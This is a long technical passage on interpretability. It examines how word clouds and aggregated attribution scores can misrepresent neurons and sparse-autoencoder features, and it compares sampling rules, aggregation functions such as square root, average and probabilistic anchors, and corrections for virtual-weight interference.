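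A few unusual texts also kept reappearing. In the Quora corpus, the 1 per cent of questions furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant 1 or even 10 per cent of questions didn't eliminate the illusion.

The results also depended on the annotator. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6, so some of the patterns may have been subjective.

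Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can represent a concept such as mathematics. With a global concept, moving in one direction leads to more mathematical texts, wherever the starting point. With a dataset-level concept, the direction does this only in the region that one corpus occupies. With a local concept, mathematical texts are close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them. A word cloud made from one corpus's top-scoring texts could look the same in all three cases, but only a global concept would justify a general claim about the feature.

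They did find some global directions. They took 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's value, and checked whether each token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This would happen by chance $2/5! = 1.7$ per cent of the time. Within a single corpus, between 22.7 and 29.6 per cent of neuron-token pairs showed a steady change. Only 1.9 per cent did so in all four corpora at once, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The tokens that most often changed steadily included the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are". Measures like tf-idf give these words little weight, so an ordinary word cloud might hide a feature's most general pattern.

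This test used each neuron's whole range of values. Bolukbasi and colleagues expect global concepts to be hard to spot in a top-ten list, partly because a direction can combine several of them. If a direction combined ten concepts, the list might contain one text for each and look random.

### Does a more varied corpus help?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) suggest in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* that their approach may avoid the illusion. They studied next-token neurons, each of which strongly promotes one particular token. They found these neurons by comparing each neuron's output weights with every token in the vocabulary, much as the output scores described earlier do for SAE features. They kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and, for each neuron, collected the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. The prompts came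 from the Pile, a large public collection of code, books, academic writing and other text.

They are optimistic for two reasons. A neuron that promotes "as" should do so in any kind of text, and the Pile is varied enough to make a consistent pattern more meaningful. Each of the 50 sets of prompts they counted came from at least two parts of the Pile, and 36 came from four or more.

The first reason holds for the neuron's output, because the neuron's label comes from its weights, which don't depend on the corpus. But the contexts in which it activates can vary between corpora. In business news they might mostly be "as early as" and "as high as", and in another corpus mostly "such as".

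The second reason is weaker, because mixing corpora can hide the illusion instead of removing it. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations for a neuron in two corpora. In 62 per cent of comparisons, every top text from one corpus scored higher than every top text from the other. In those cases, a top-ten list for the combined corpora would have come entirely from one of them, and the neuron's second meaning would have disappeared. A varied corpus helps most when researchers rank each part separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's highest activations could all come from one kind of text, and that they didn't study weaker activations.

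### SAE features on several corpora

The closest test for SAE features is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), which described the same features using the Pile, C4 (a collection of general web text), Wikipedia, and computer code. It used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the ten passages that activated it most strongly. A language model then used the description to guess which other passages would activate the feature, and the accuracy of its guesses was the feature's score.

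If a score reflects the feature and not the corpus, features that score high on one corpus should score high on the others. To test this, van der Ben and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Across the four corpora, that share was 0.15 for Pythia-160M and 0.41 for Apertus-8B. They count anything below 0.5 as poor.

When they stayed with the Pile and five times drew ten random passages from a feature's top 100, the shares were just 0.18 and 0.07. Some of what looks like a change of meaning between corpora may therefore come from which passages happened to be drawn.

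Average scores did not reflect any of this. For Pythia-160M, they stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. That may be why Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that using the SAE's own training data made little difference to their scores.

It isn't clear whether SAE features suffer from the BERT illusion itself. The descriptions stayed similar in wording from corpus to corpus, which wouldn't happen if a feature responded to song titles in one and dates in another. This could mean that SAE features are more stable than BERT's neurons. But van der Ben and colleagues measured the similarity automatically, and automatic measures might miss a real change between two short descriptions in the same style. They also left out features that were inactive on at least one corpus, which are the ones most likely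 to depend on the type of text.

### Strong and weak activations

A summary can also mislead by using only part of a feature's activation range. Suppose a feature activates 100 times at strength 9, always in employment contracts, and 10,000 times at strength 1, in formal letters of every kind. A word cloud of the strongest activations would suggest that the feature responds to employment contracts. But the cloud would cover only about 1 per cent of the activations (100 of 10,100) and about 8 per cent of the total activation (900 of 10,900 units).

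The table compares four ways to pick 40 examples of this feature. The numbers are averages over many draws.

| How to pick 40 examples | Examples at strength 9 | Examples at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The highest activations only | 40 | 0 |
| At random from all activations | 0.4 | 39.6 |
| Four from each tenth of the activations, ranked by strength | 0.4 | 39.6 |
| Twenty with a strength above 5 and twenty below | 20 | 20 |

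Random sampling shows each kind of activation in proportion to how often it occurs, so here it would usually miss the contracts. Sampling by deciles (tenths) also favors common strengths, because every decile contains the same number of activations. Here, 910 of the 1,010 activations in the top decile have a strength of 1. To give each level of activation the same number of examples, researchers need to divide the activation scale into bands of equal width.

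Paulo and colleagues compared the first three methods on more than 500 SAE features. A language model wrote descriptions from 40 examples, and they tested the descriptions on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that didn't. Descriptions from the top examples were concise and the best at ruling out texts that didn't activate the feature. But they missed more of the texts that did, especially those that activated it weakly, and scored lower on average. Random and decile sampling had very similar scores, as expected from the invented case. Both covered more of the range, but the descriptions from deciles were sometimes too broad to be meaningful.

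Sampling practice still varies. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the research group EleutherAI samples from all ten deciles, while the N2G method uses up to 16 random activations above zero. The range of activations also depends on the SAE. Some SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero, so whether a weak activation is kept depends on which other features are active.

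### Do weak activations matter?

Weak activations are not just noise, so leaving them out can hide part of what a feature responds to. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. They had another model rate how well a feature's description fitted about 1,000 of the texts that activated it. For the four features they present, the strongest activations all fitted the description very well, and the fit got worse as the activations weakened. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded most strongly to the bridge itself and more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. A feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts.

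Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. Activation strength may reflect how confident the model is that the concept is present, or how central an example of it the text is. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or similar features may interfere with each other. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows at low strengths, in which case a researcher would need to see the weak examples.

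They aren't very concerned about the weakest activations, because the largest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also observed that setting activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. This is good evidence that very weak activations often contribute little, though they chose the four features for being easy to interpret.

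The case for covering the whole range comes from images. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier, ResNet-50, one at a time and measured how its accuracy and its loss changed on each image. They combined the two changes into an impact $I(x)$ for each image $x$ and ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron. The share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of the images is

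$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta |D|} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I(x)|},$$

where $D$ is the set of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image in position $i$ of the ranking. The top 0.2 per cent, which is 100 images, accounted for about 1.5 per cent of a neuron's impact. The top 10 per cent accounted for 31 per cent, and the top half for 77 per cent.

This doesn't contradict Templeton and colleagues. An image in the top 0.2 per cent had more than seven times the impact of an average image, but the other images were so numerous that they had far more impact in total. In the invented case, one activation in a contract counts as much as nine in ordinary letters, but the letters still make up 92 per cent of the total.

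Weaker activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One ResNet-50 neuron responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as $w_1 \times \text{dog} + w_2 \times \text{pet}$, and choose the weights to predict its activation on all images.

Their percentages probably don't apply directly to SAE features. The formula adds up absolute values, so small random changes on thousands of images add to the total instead of cancelling out. An SAE feature is also zero on almost all texts, and switching it off there changes nothing. Researchers could still use the method on an SAE feature by switching off only its weak activations and checking whether the model's output changes.

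Adding weak examples doesn't always make a feature clearer. In experiments with SAE features for images, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) had a language model predict which of two images would activate a feature more. Images with low activations alone couldn't separate concepts that tended to occur together. The model's predictions improved in seven of eight settings when the researchers also showed it how altering the feature changed an image.

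### A sampling rule

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a practical compromise. For each feature it takes up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activations above zero, and it keeps separate articles for testing. In the invented case this would give about ten contracts and twenty letters. A small group at medium strength could still slip through, so equal bands are safer than quarters. With that change, and with the corpora kept apart, a reasonable procedure for a word cloud is:

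1. Choose three or four corpora of different kinds, including the kind of text for which the summary will matter.
2. In each corpus separately, take the ten strongest examples and five random ones from each of four equal bands between zero and the feature's maximum. Use no more than one example per document.
3. Draw separate clouds for strong and weak activations, and give the share of all activations and of total activation that each covers.
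4. Repeat the random draws, and replace the ten strongest examples with ten drawn from the top 100. Distrust any word that appears in only one version.
5. Keep some texts from every corpus for testing.

A corpus is probably too narrow if it can't supply enough examples. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled features from Pythia-160M and found that 258 were active at least once in their selection from the Pile, but only 143 had ten activating passages. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, and on average 15 per cent of the features in its larger SAE never activated. That share was only 1 per cent with text closer to the SAE's training data, and only 5 per cent with longer passages of 1,024 tokens.

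Other signs are visible in the examples. The strongest ones may share a format or an opening phrase more than a subject, or the same few texts, such as the question about Snoop Dogg, may rank at the top for many unrelated features. Random texts from the corpus may also show the same pattern as the top ones, in which case the pattern comes from the corpus, not the feature.

It also helps to write a few new texts that fit the summary and check whether they activate the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight SAE features whose descriptions scored above 0.9 in an automatic test, although none of the new texts written to match their examples activated them. For three of the eight, the problem may be that the new texts began with the words that were supposed to activate the feature.

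## Combining scores across many texts

In a sample of a few thousand texts, "the" may appear in nearly all of them and "mouths" only once. Scoring the tokens gives thousands of scores for "the" and one for "mouths", but a word cloud uses one number per word. An aggregation function combines each word's scores into that number. The choice of function determines which words appear in the cloud, and two reasonable functions can produce lists with no words in common from the same scores.

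Most research on aggregation functions deals with a classifier's predicted classes, not with hidden features. Much of the arithmetic also works for a feature if its activation replaces the class probability.

### Sums, square roots and averages

Let $W_{ij}$ be the score of word $j$ in text $i$. The simplest function adds up the sizes of a word's scores, $\sum_i |W_{ij}|$. Two others come from work on LIME, an attribution method from 2016 that alters a text many times and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, give LIME's own function for ranking words as a square root, and propose an average as an alternative:

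$$I^{\text{sqrt}}_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad I^{\text{avg}}_j = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i : W_{ij} \neq 0\}}.$$

The denominator of the average is the number of texts in which the word has a score other than zero.

Taking the square root of each word's total keeps the words in the same order but shrinks the ratios between their values. A word with a total of 100 gets 10 times the value of a word with a total of 1, instead of 100 times.

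*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) gives LIME's function differently, as $\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}^2}$, which can change the order of the words. Suppose one word scores 3 in a single text and another scores 1 in each of four texts. The formula from van der Linden and colleagues gives them 1.73 and 2, so the frequent word comes first, while the formula in *NormLime* gives them 3 and 2, so the rare word comes first. The two formulas agree when every score is 0 or 1.

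Scores of 0 and 1 are what Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, work with. They use a method called Anchor, which keeps one word of a text in place, masks other words at random and lets a small language model fill the gaps. The word is an "anchor" if the classifier's prediction $f$ survives these changes often enough:

$$\Pr\left[f(x) = f(d) \mid \text{the word stays in place}\right] \geq \tau,$$

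where $d$ is the original text, $x$ an altered copy and $\tau$ a threshold. For each word $w$ in the texts of a class, Mor and colleagues count the occurrences that are anchors, $A^+(w)$, and those that aren't, $A^-(w)$. The square root becomes $\sqrt{A^+(w)}$, and the average becomes

$$\frac{A^+(w)}{A^+(w) + A^-(w)}.$$

This average divides by all occurrences of the word, including those with a score of zero. If it left those out, every word that was ever an anchor would get exactly 1. Anyone averaging scores from a method that sets many of them to zero should therefore check which denominator the software uses.

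For a feature, an occurrence could count as important if removing the word lowers the activation by, say, a tenth.

### One table, three winners

Mor and colleagues set out to fix a weakness in both the sum and the average. Attribution scores are noisy, so a very common word will sometimes get a high score by accident, and a sum accumulates these errors. An average avoids this but gives its highest possible value to a word that occurs once and happens to be important that time.

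Their own function starts from a simple model of how the words got into the texts. At an unimportant position, the word comes from a background distribution $p$. At an important position, it comes from a second distribution $q$ with probability $\alpha$. With probability $1 - \alpha$ the anchor is a false alarm and the word comes from the background after all. The share of a word among the important positions should therefore be $\alpha q(w) + (1 - \alpha) p(w)$. Setting this equal to the observed share, estimating $p$ from the unimportant positions and solving for $q$ gives

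$$\tilde{q}(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) \cdot \frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Mor and colleagues used, this is twice the word's share of the important occurrences minus its share of the unimportant ones. The table applies the three functions to an invented collection with only three words.

| Word | Important | Unimportant | Square root | Average | Probabilistic, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
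|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 40 | 1,960 | **6.32** | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| "refund" | 30 | 20 | 5.48 | 0.60 | **0.83** |
| "mouths" | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.03 |

Each function ranks a different word first. The square root ranks "the" first because the word is so common, even though 98 per cent of its occurrences are unimportant. The average ranks "mouths" first because of a single occurrence. The probabilistic function ranks "refund" first, with a score of $2 \times 30/71 - 20/1980 = 0.83$. "The" has a larger share of the important occurrences, 40 of 71, but the correction removes almost all of its score because the word also makes up 1,960 of the 1,980 unimportant ones.

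The result depends on $\alpha$, which the researcher has to choose. Above about 0.86, the correction is too small and "the" ranks first instead of "refund". Below about 0.43, the value for "the" is negative. Mor and colleagues turn such values into proper probabilities by smoothing, which doesn't change the order.

A simpler repair is to drop every word with fewer than five occurrences, which removes "mouths" and leaves "refund" at the top of the average. Mor and colleagues tested a version of this too. Another is to filter out stop words (common words such as "the" and "it"), but these can be the most important words. When Mor and colleagues ranked words for genuine toy reviews, as opposed to spam, "not" and "but" came first, and filtering out stop words removed both. Filtering a feature cloud in the same way would hide a feature that responds to negation.

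### Other classes and other words

A word can also rank highly because it matters a little to everything. Van der Linden and colleagues reduce the value of such words by measuring how evenly a word's importance is spread over the classes. For word $j$ and class $c$, with $S_c$ as the texts assigned to that class,

$$p_{cj} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_c} |W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_{c'}} |W_{ij}|}}, \qquad H_j = -\sum_c p_{cj} \log p_{cj}.$$

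The entropy $H_j$ is 0 if the word matters to one class only and reaches its maximum if the word matters equally to all of them. The final value is the square root multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1:

$$I^{H}_j = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I^{\text{sqrt}}_j.$$

A word tied to a single class keeps its full value, while the most evenly spread word drops to zero. A rare word often has an entropy of 0 too, but its square root is small, so it doesn't rank at the top as it does with the average.

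A single feature has no classes to compare, but with a whole dictionary of features, each feature could be treated as a class. If "the" slightly activates hundreds of features, it would then score lower in every cloud.

NormLIME, the function that Ahern and colleagues propose, corrects for the other words in the same text. Let $E_j$ be the set of texts in which word $j$ has a weight other than zero. Then

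$$S_j = \frac{1}{|E_j|} \sum_{i \in E_j} \frac{|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k |W_{ik}|}\, |W_{ij}|.$$

NormLIME multiplies each word's weight by the word's share of all the weight in its text, so words that dominate their texts count for more. A word with a weight of 2 contributes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ in a text whose weights add up to 4, but only $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ in a text whose weights add up to 20.

The main evidence for NormLIME comes from images of handwritten digits. Ahern and colleagues asked people which of four pictures best highlighted the pixels that distinguish a digit from the other nine. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME got 939 votes, LIME's function 438, and two gradient methods 151 and 132. People clearly preferred NormLIME's pictures, but a picture that convinces people may still misrepresent the network. The result also may not apply to text, because every image has the same pixels,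 whereas a word may occur in only one text. NormLIME still averages over the texts that use a word, so "mouths" could rank first again.

### Why two removal tests disagree

Researchers usually compare aggregation functions by removing the top-ranked words and measuring how much the model's confidence drops. Van der Linden and colleagues did this with a sentiment classifier for 3,000 sentences and a classifier for the twenty newsgroups. They ranked all words with each function, then removed words from every text in that order, up to 20 from each sentence and 50 from each newsgroup post. The square-root function did only slightly better than removing words at random. The average and the entropy-weighted function did much better, with the average slightly ahead on sentiment and the entropy-weighted function ahead on newsgroups.

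Mor and colleagues got the opposite result for the average, which did worse than the square root. They also removed words, but only those on a fixed list of the top $k$. A text that contains none of the listed words stays as it is. Their measure is an adapted form of the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC}^k = \frac{1}{k+1}\, \underset{d}{\text{avg}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\hat{f}(d) - \hat{f}(d^i)\right),$$

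where $\hat{f}(d)$ is the probability that the model gives to the class and $d^i$ is the text without the first $i$ words on the list. For a single text with $k = 2$, suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when the first word goes and to 0.5 when the second goes too. The measure is then $(0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.23$.

The change in the removal rule probably explains most of the disagreement. If "mouths" occurs in one of 1,000 texts, removing it can lower the average probability by at most 0.001, so a list of rare words is bound to score badly in Mor and colleagues' test. The older test removes each text's own highest-ranked words, so it doesn't matter whether those words occur in other texts. The studies also used different attribution methods and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the removal rule.

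The fixed list is the better test for a word cloud. Readers take its twenty or so words as a description of the feature in general, so it makes sense to measure how much those words matter across the corpus.

### Similar test scores, different words

Mor and colleagues used four classification tasks. Two involved the sentiment of tweets, one about the coronavirus and the other about the documentary *The Social Dilemma*, and two involved detecting spam in Amazon reviews, one for toys and the other for home and kitchen products. They kept only texts of up to 200 characters, because each word has less influence in a longer text and Anchor found fewer anchors there. They trained three kinds of classifier (logistic regression, BERT and its more recent relative DeBERTa) and looked for the top 20 words of each class in the test texts.

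The probabilistic function's AOPC curve was consistently the steepest at the start, but over the whole list the square root and entropy-weighted functions did about as well. The entropy weighting had little effect because most anchors appeared in only one class, which made the correction factor nearly the same for most words. The average was the weakest of the four functions. Results were similar for all three classifiers.

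The word lists differ much more than the curves. These are the top ten words for genuine toy reviews and for spam reviews of home and kitchen products:

| Function | Genuine toy reviews | Spam reviews of home products |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it, would, waste, only, price | great, love, best, excellent, perfect, loves, wonderful, happy, pleased, good |
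| Square root | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to, this, broke, was, small | great, love, best, good, and, my, I, perfect, loves, ever |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone, files, obscure, faint, health | castle, boys, visited, wars, kumar, vibrant, lavender, implement, farewell, silky |

The average shares no words with the other functions. The probabilistic function and the square root share six of ten words in each column, and the rest of the square root's words are mostly grammatical words such as "the", "to" and "my". In the coronavirus tweets, "corona" ranked in the square root's top 20 for positive sentiment but only around 750th for the probabilistic function. The word occurs in tweets of every kind on the subject, so it does little to explain what makes a tweet positive.

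AOPC barely reflects these differences. Removing "the" may damage a text enough to lower the model's confidence, and replacing one strong word with another may not change the average. Mor and colleagues argue that the probabilistic lists are more useful even though AOPC doesn't show it. A reader certainly learns more from "waste" and "price" than from "to" and "this", but that is a judgement about readability. A cloud with a good removal score isn't necessarily informative, and two clouds with the same score may lead readers to different guesses about the model.

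Mor and colleagues also wrote short sentences that each contained a word from the probabilistic top ten, and appended them to every text of the opposite class. They then replaced the word with a similar one, or left it out, and measured the drop in the classifier's accuracy again.

| Class of the top word | Top word | Drop | Replacement | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine toy reviews | disappointed | 32% | unsatisfied | 2% |
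| Genuine toy reviews | small | 60% | usual | 8% |
| Spam toy reviews | classic | 52% | board | 0% |
| Spam toy reviews | love | 44% | animals | 6% |
| Positive coronavirus tweets | hand | 44% | (left out) | 2% |
| Positive coronavirus tweets | support | 62% | back | 1% |
| Negative coronavirus tweets | crisis | 62% | situation | 2% |
| Negative coronavirus tweets | crude | 57% | (left out) | 7% |

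The top words lowered accuracy by 52 per cent on average and the controls by 3.5 per cent, which is strong evidence that the listed words affect the classifiers. The most striking case is "hand", which is on the list because of hand sanitiser. A sentence about buying sanitisers had almost no effect without that word.

The test doesn't show that the probabilistic function is better than the square root, because it used no top words from other functions. "Small" is also in the square root's top ten for genuine toy reviews, and "hand" comes first in both lists for positive tweets. Mor and colleagues wrote the eight sentences themselves, so the drops may not be typical of other top words.

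### Making it fast enough

Scoring one word with Anchor requires many altered texts, so the method is slow on a whole collection. When Mor and colleagues ran the released code on 10,000 texts, it took almost two days, and a more efficient version still took over an hour. They cut the running time by a factor of up to 30 by accepting less precise scores for single words and not scoring every word.

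The program starts with the texts that the classifier is most confident about and keeps a provisional list of the top words. Before scoring a new word, it calculates the highest score the word could reach if all its remaining occurrences were anchors, and skips the word if that score is too low for the list. This cuts the running time by 30 to 40 per cent. The program also chooses the replacement for each masked word from 50 suggestions instead of 500, requires less statistical certainty for each anchor, and lowers the threshold $\tau$ for words that have often been anchors before. It leaves out stop words and words with fewer than five occurrences.

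Using fewer suggestions consistently improved the AOPC scores, while lowering the threshold reduced them the most. With everything combined, the scores generally fell a little, and the list usually kept about 80 per cent of its words. The same approach could help with leave-one-out scores for a feature. Errors in single scores matter less when hundreds of scores are combined into one number, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

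### Scores with opposite signs

Suppose a feature responds to approval in product reviews. The word "cheap" raises its activation by 4 in "cheap and reliable" and lowers it by 4 in "cheap plastic that broke". The average is $(4 - 4)/2 = 0$, so "cheap" disappears from the cloud even though it affected the feature in both reviews.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) point out in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools avoid the problem by averaging absolute values. They call the results makeshift because the methods were designed to explain single predictions. Averaging absolute values gives "cheap" a score of 4, the same as a word that raises the activation by 4 in every text or one that lowers it by 4 in every text. A cloud of these values shows which words change the activation but not in which direction.

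Adding up positive and negative scores separately is better. "Cheap" would then have a positive average of 2 and a negative average of −2 over all its occurrences. A word that always helps would have 4 and 0, and a word that always hurts would have 0 and −4. The two clouds that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues drew for each LSTM feature partly do this. A word that appears in both clouds suggests that the feature depends on context and that the texts should be sorted into groups before averaging.

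Counting anchors loses the sign of a word's effect in another way. An anchor is a word that keeps the prediction from changing, so a word that works against the prediction generally won't be counted. For an approval feature, the counts would include "cheap" in the favourable reviews but omit its effect in the others.

### Long texts and strong activations

A word's score also depends on the length of the text. Because LRP divides a feature's activation among the words, an activation of 8 gives each word in a four-word review an average score of 2, and each word in a 400-word review an average of 0.02. Adding up raw scores therefore gives words from short texts much more weight. Van der Linden and colleagues note the same problem with LIME, and add that scores grow with the predicted value being explained.

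A common remedy is to divide all scores in a text by their $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Scores of 3 and 4 become 0.6 and 0.8, and so do scores of 30 and 40. This removes the effect of activation strength but only part of the effect of text length. In a text of $n$ equally important words, each word gets a score of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.05 for 400. Dividing by the largest score instead would give every word a score of 1 in both texts.

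Normalising each text's scores makes a text that barely activates the feature count as much as one that activates it fully. This helps show what the feature responds to across its whole range, but a cloud meant to show what drives most of the activation needs the raw scores. The choice matters less if strong and weak activations have separate clouds, because the texts in each cloud then have similar strengths.

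Activation strength matters even more when one summary covers several features. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, when it wrote out its reasoning on mathematical problems and when it went straight to the solution. They trained a separate SAE for each mode and chose the 20 features with the largest total activation. Then they pooled the tokens that activated these features, ranked them by activation and looked at which features the top 100 tokens came from.

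| Mode | Leading feature | Easy problems | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 4416 | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Straight to the solution | 10770 | 37% | 83% | 100% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model follows a stable path when it reasons in writing, whatever the difficulty, and adapts its combination of features when it doesn't. But feature 4416 has larger activations than the others, averaging between 72.8 and 75.2, against about 53 for the next highest, feature 8893. In one of their heatmaps, they divided each feature's activations by its maximum across the three levels of difficulty. They describe no such step for the token ranking, so a feature with a naturally larger scale would fill most of the places.

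The rise towards 100 per cent may also come from the different numbers of problems. The easy set has 40, the medium set 60 and the hard collection 8,476. If the whole hard collection was used, the top 100 tokens were a far smaller fraction of all its tokens than in the other sets, and only the feature with the highest peaks could still appear among them.

Suppressing features gives a different impression of which ones matter than pooling their tokens does. Feature 28634 accounted for none of the top 100 tokens on easy problems, so a word cloud of the pooled tokens would have left it out. Yet suppressing it removed 40 instances of mathematical notation per 1,000 tokens, compared with 35 for feature 4416. It also removed the formatted final answer from every solution, whereas 10 per cent of solutions kept the formatted answer when feature 4416 was suppressed.

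The simplest solution is to make one cloud per feature. If several features have to share a cloud, each feature's activations should be divided by its own maximum, or each feature should contribute the same number of tokens.

### Keywords that keep coming back

The scores that go into an aggregate may depend on chance differences between training runs. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021) addressed this in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* by training the same classifier 100 times to sort 38,760 web texts into eight genres, such as news and other narratives, how-to pages, discussions and song lyrics.

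In each of 100 rounds, they trained the classifier on a random two-thirds of the texts and scored the words of the remaining third with integrated gradients. They used only texts that the classifier had assigned correctly, divided the scores in each text by their $L_2$ norm and kept the 20 highest-scoring words. Each word's value for a genre was its average score. They then discarded words that were selected in fewer than about 60 rounds or that occurred in five texts or fewer.

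Many of the remaining keywords are predictable. Those for discussions include "question", "faq", "forum" and "answer", and those for how-to pages include "how", "recipe" and "tips", all selected in 99 or 100 per cent of rounds. On average, 82 of a genre's top 100 keywords were unique to that genre. No word passed the threshold for spoken texts. The classifier was bad at recognising them, and its results varied widely between rounds, so a list of twenty keywords would have been misleading because the words would have changed in the next round.

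Recurring keywords can still be misleading. "Psalms" has the highest score for opinion pieces and came up in 94 per cent of rounds, probably because the collection contains many religious texts labelled as opinion. Every round draws on that same collection, so retraining can't remove its peculiarities. We would need another corpus to tell whether the word is typical of opinion pieces in general.

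Retraining doesn't work for a hidden feature, because the new network may have no matching feature. Researchers could still apply the threshold to repeated random draws of texts for a single network, keeping in the cloud only the words that return in at least 60 per cent of the draws.

### From words to other features

Beyond the first layers of a language model, a feature responds to other features as much as to words. A list of the features that activate it most would be another kind of aggregated summary, and their labels could be shown as a word cloud. Anthropic's researchers worked on such lists in *Circuit Tracing* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to imitate the model's MLP layers, which do the processing between the attention steps.

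Each feature $s$ adds its decoder vectors to a shared stream of information, and a later feature $t$ reads the stream with its encoder vector. The strength of the direct connection is

$$V_{st} = \left\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \right\rangle,$$

where the sum runs over the layers between the two features. This "virtual weight" is the same for every input. The problem is that millions of features share the stream, so almost any two of them have some connection, even if they are never active together. Such accidental connections are called interference. For a feature that leads the model to name a game, many of the largest virtual weights came from features with no clear relation to games.

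*Circuit Tracing* corrects the weights with statistics on how often features are active together. With $a_i$ as the activation of the source, $a_j$ as that of the target and $\mathbb{E}$ as the average over all tokens,

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\right] V_{ij}, \qquad V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

Expected residual attribution (ERA) counts the source's activation only at tokens where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often mix several meanings. The following example uses 1,000 tokens and a target active at ten of them, always with a strength of 2.

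| Source feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated: never active with the target | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific: strength 3 at eight of the target's ten tokens | 1 | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| Ubiquitous: strength 10 at every token | 0.3 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| Inhibiting: switches the target off whenever it is active | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, which the raw weights would have ranked first. In the game example, it also made many more of the top connections understandable. But the ubiquitous feature now comes first, much as "the" did with the square root. *Circuit Tracing* reports that many tiny virtual weights got high TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together. The inhibiting feature disappears, for the same reason that "not" scored zero under LRP when it had turned a feature off. Neither measure includes influence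 that passes through attention.

Restricting the inputs is another way to deal with interference. For additions of two numbers below 100, the researchers kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the raw connections among these features then made sense.

Later work confirmed that large weights can be useless. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) examines a one-layer transformer, small enough to measure the effect of individual weights on its predictions. For the token "IN", the largest virtual weight to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training texts. The weight can therefore only make predictions worse. The researchers measured a weight's effectiveness as

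$$\frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right],$$

where $a$ is what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token and $p$ is the model's probabilities for those tokens. On this measure, the weight for "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the most effective weights from "IN", and the top of the list consisted of plausible capital-letter endings. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from a training loss of about 3.33.

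Sorting by effectiveness didn't remove every harmful weight, and sometimes the raw weights were good enough. For example, a feature for Chinese text had sensible tokens at the top whether they were sorted by raw weight or by effectiveness. The paper describes ERA and TWERA as rough substitutes for effectiveness that may be practical in larger models, where measuring the effect on predictions takes too much computation.

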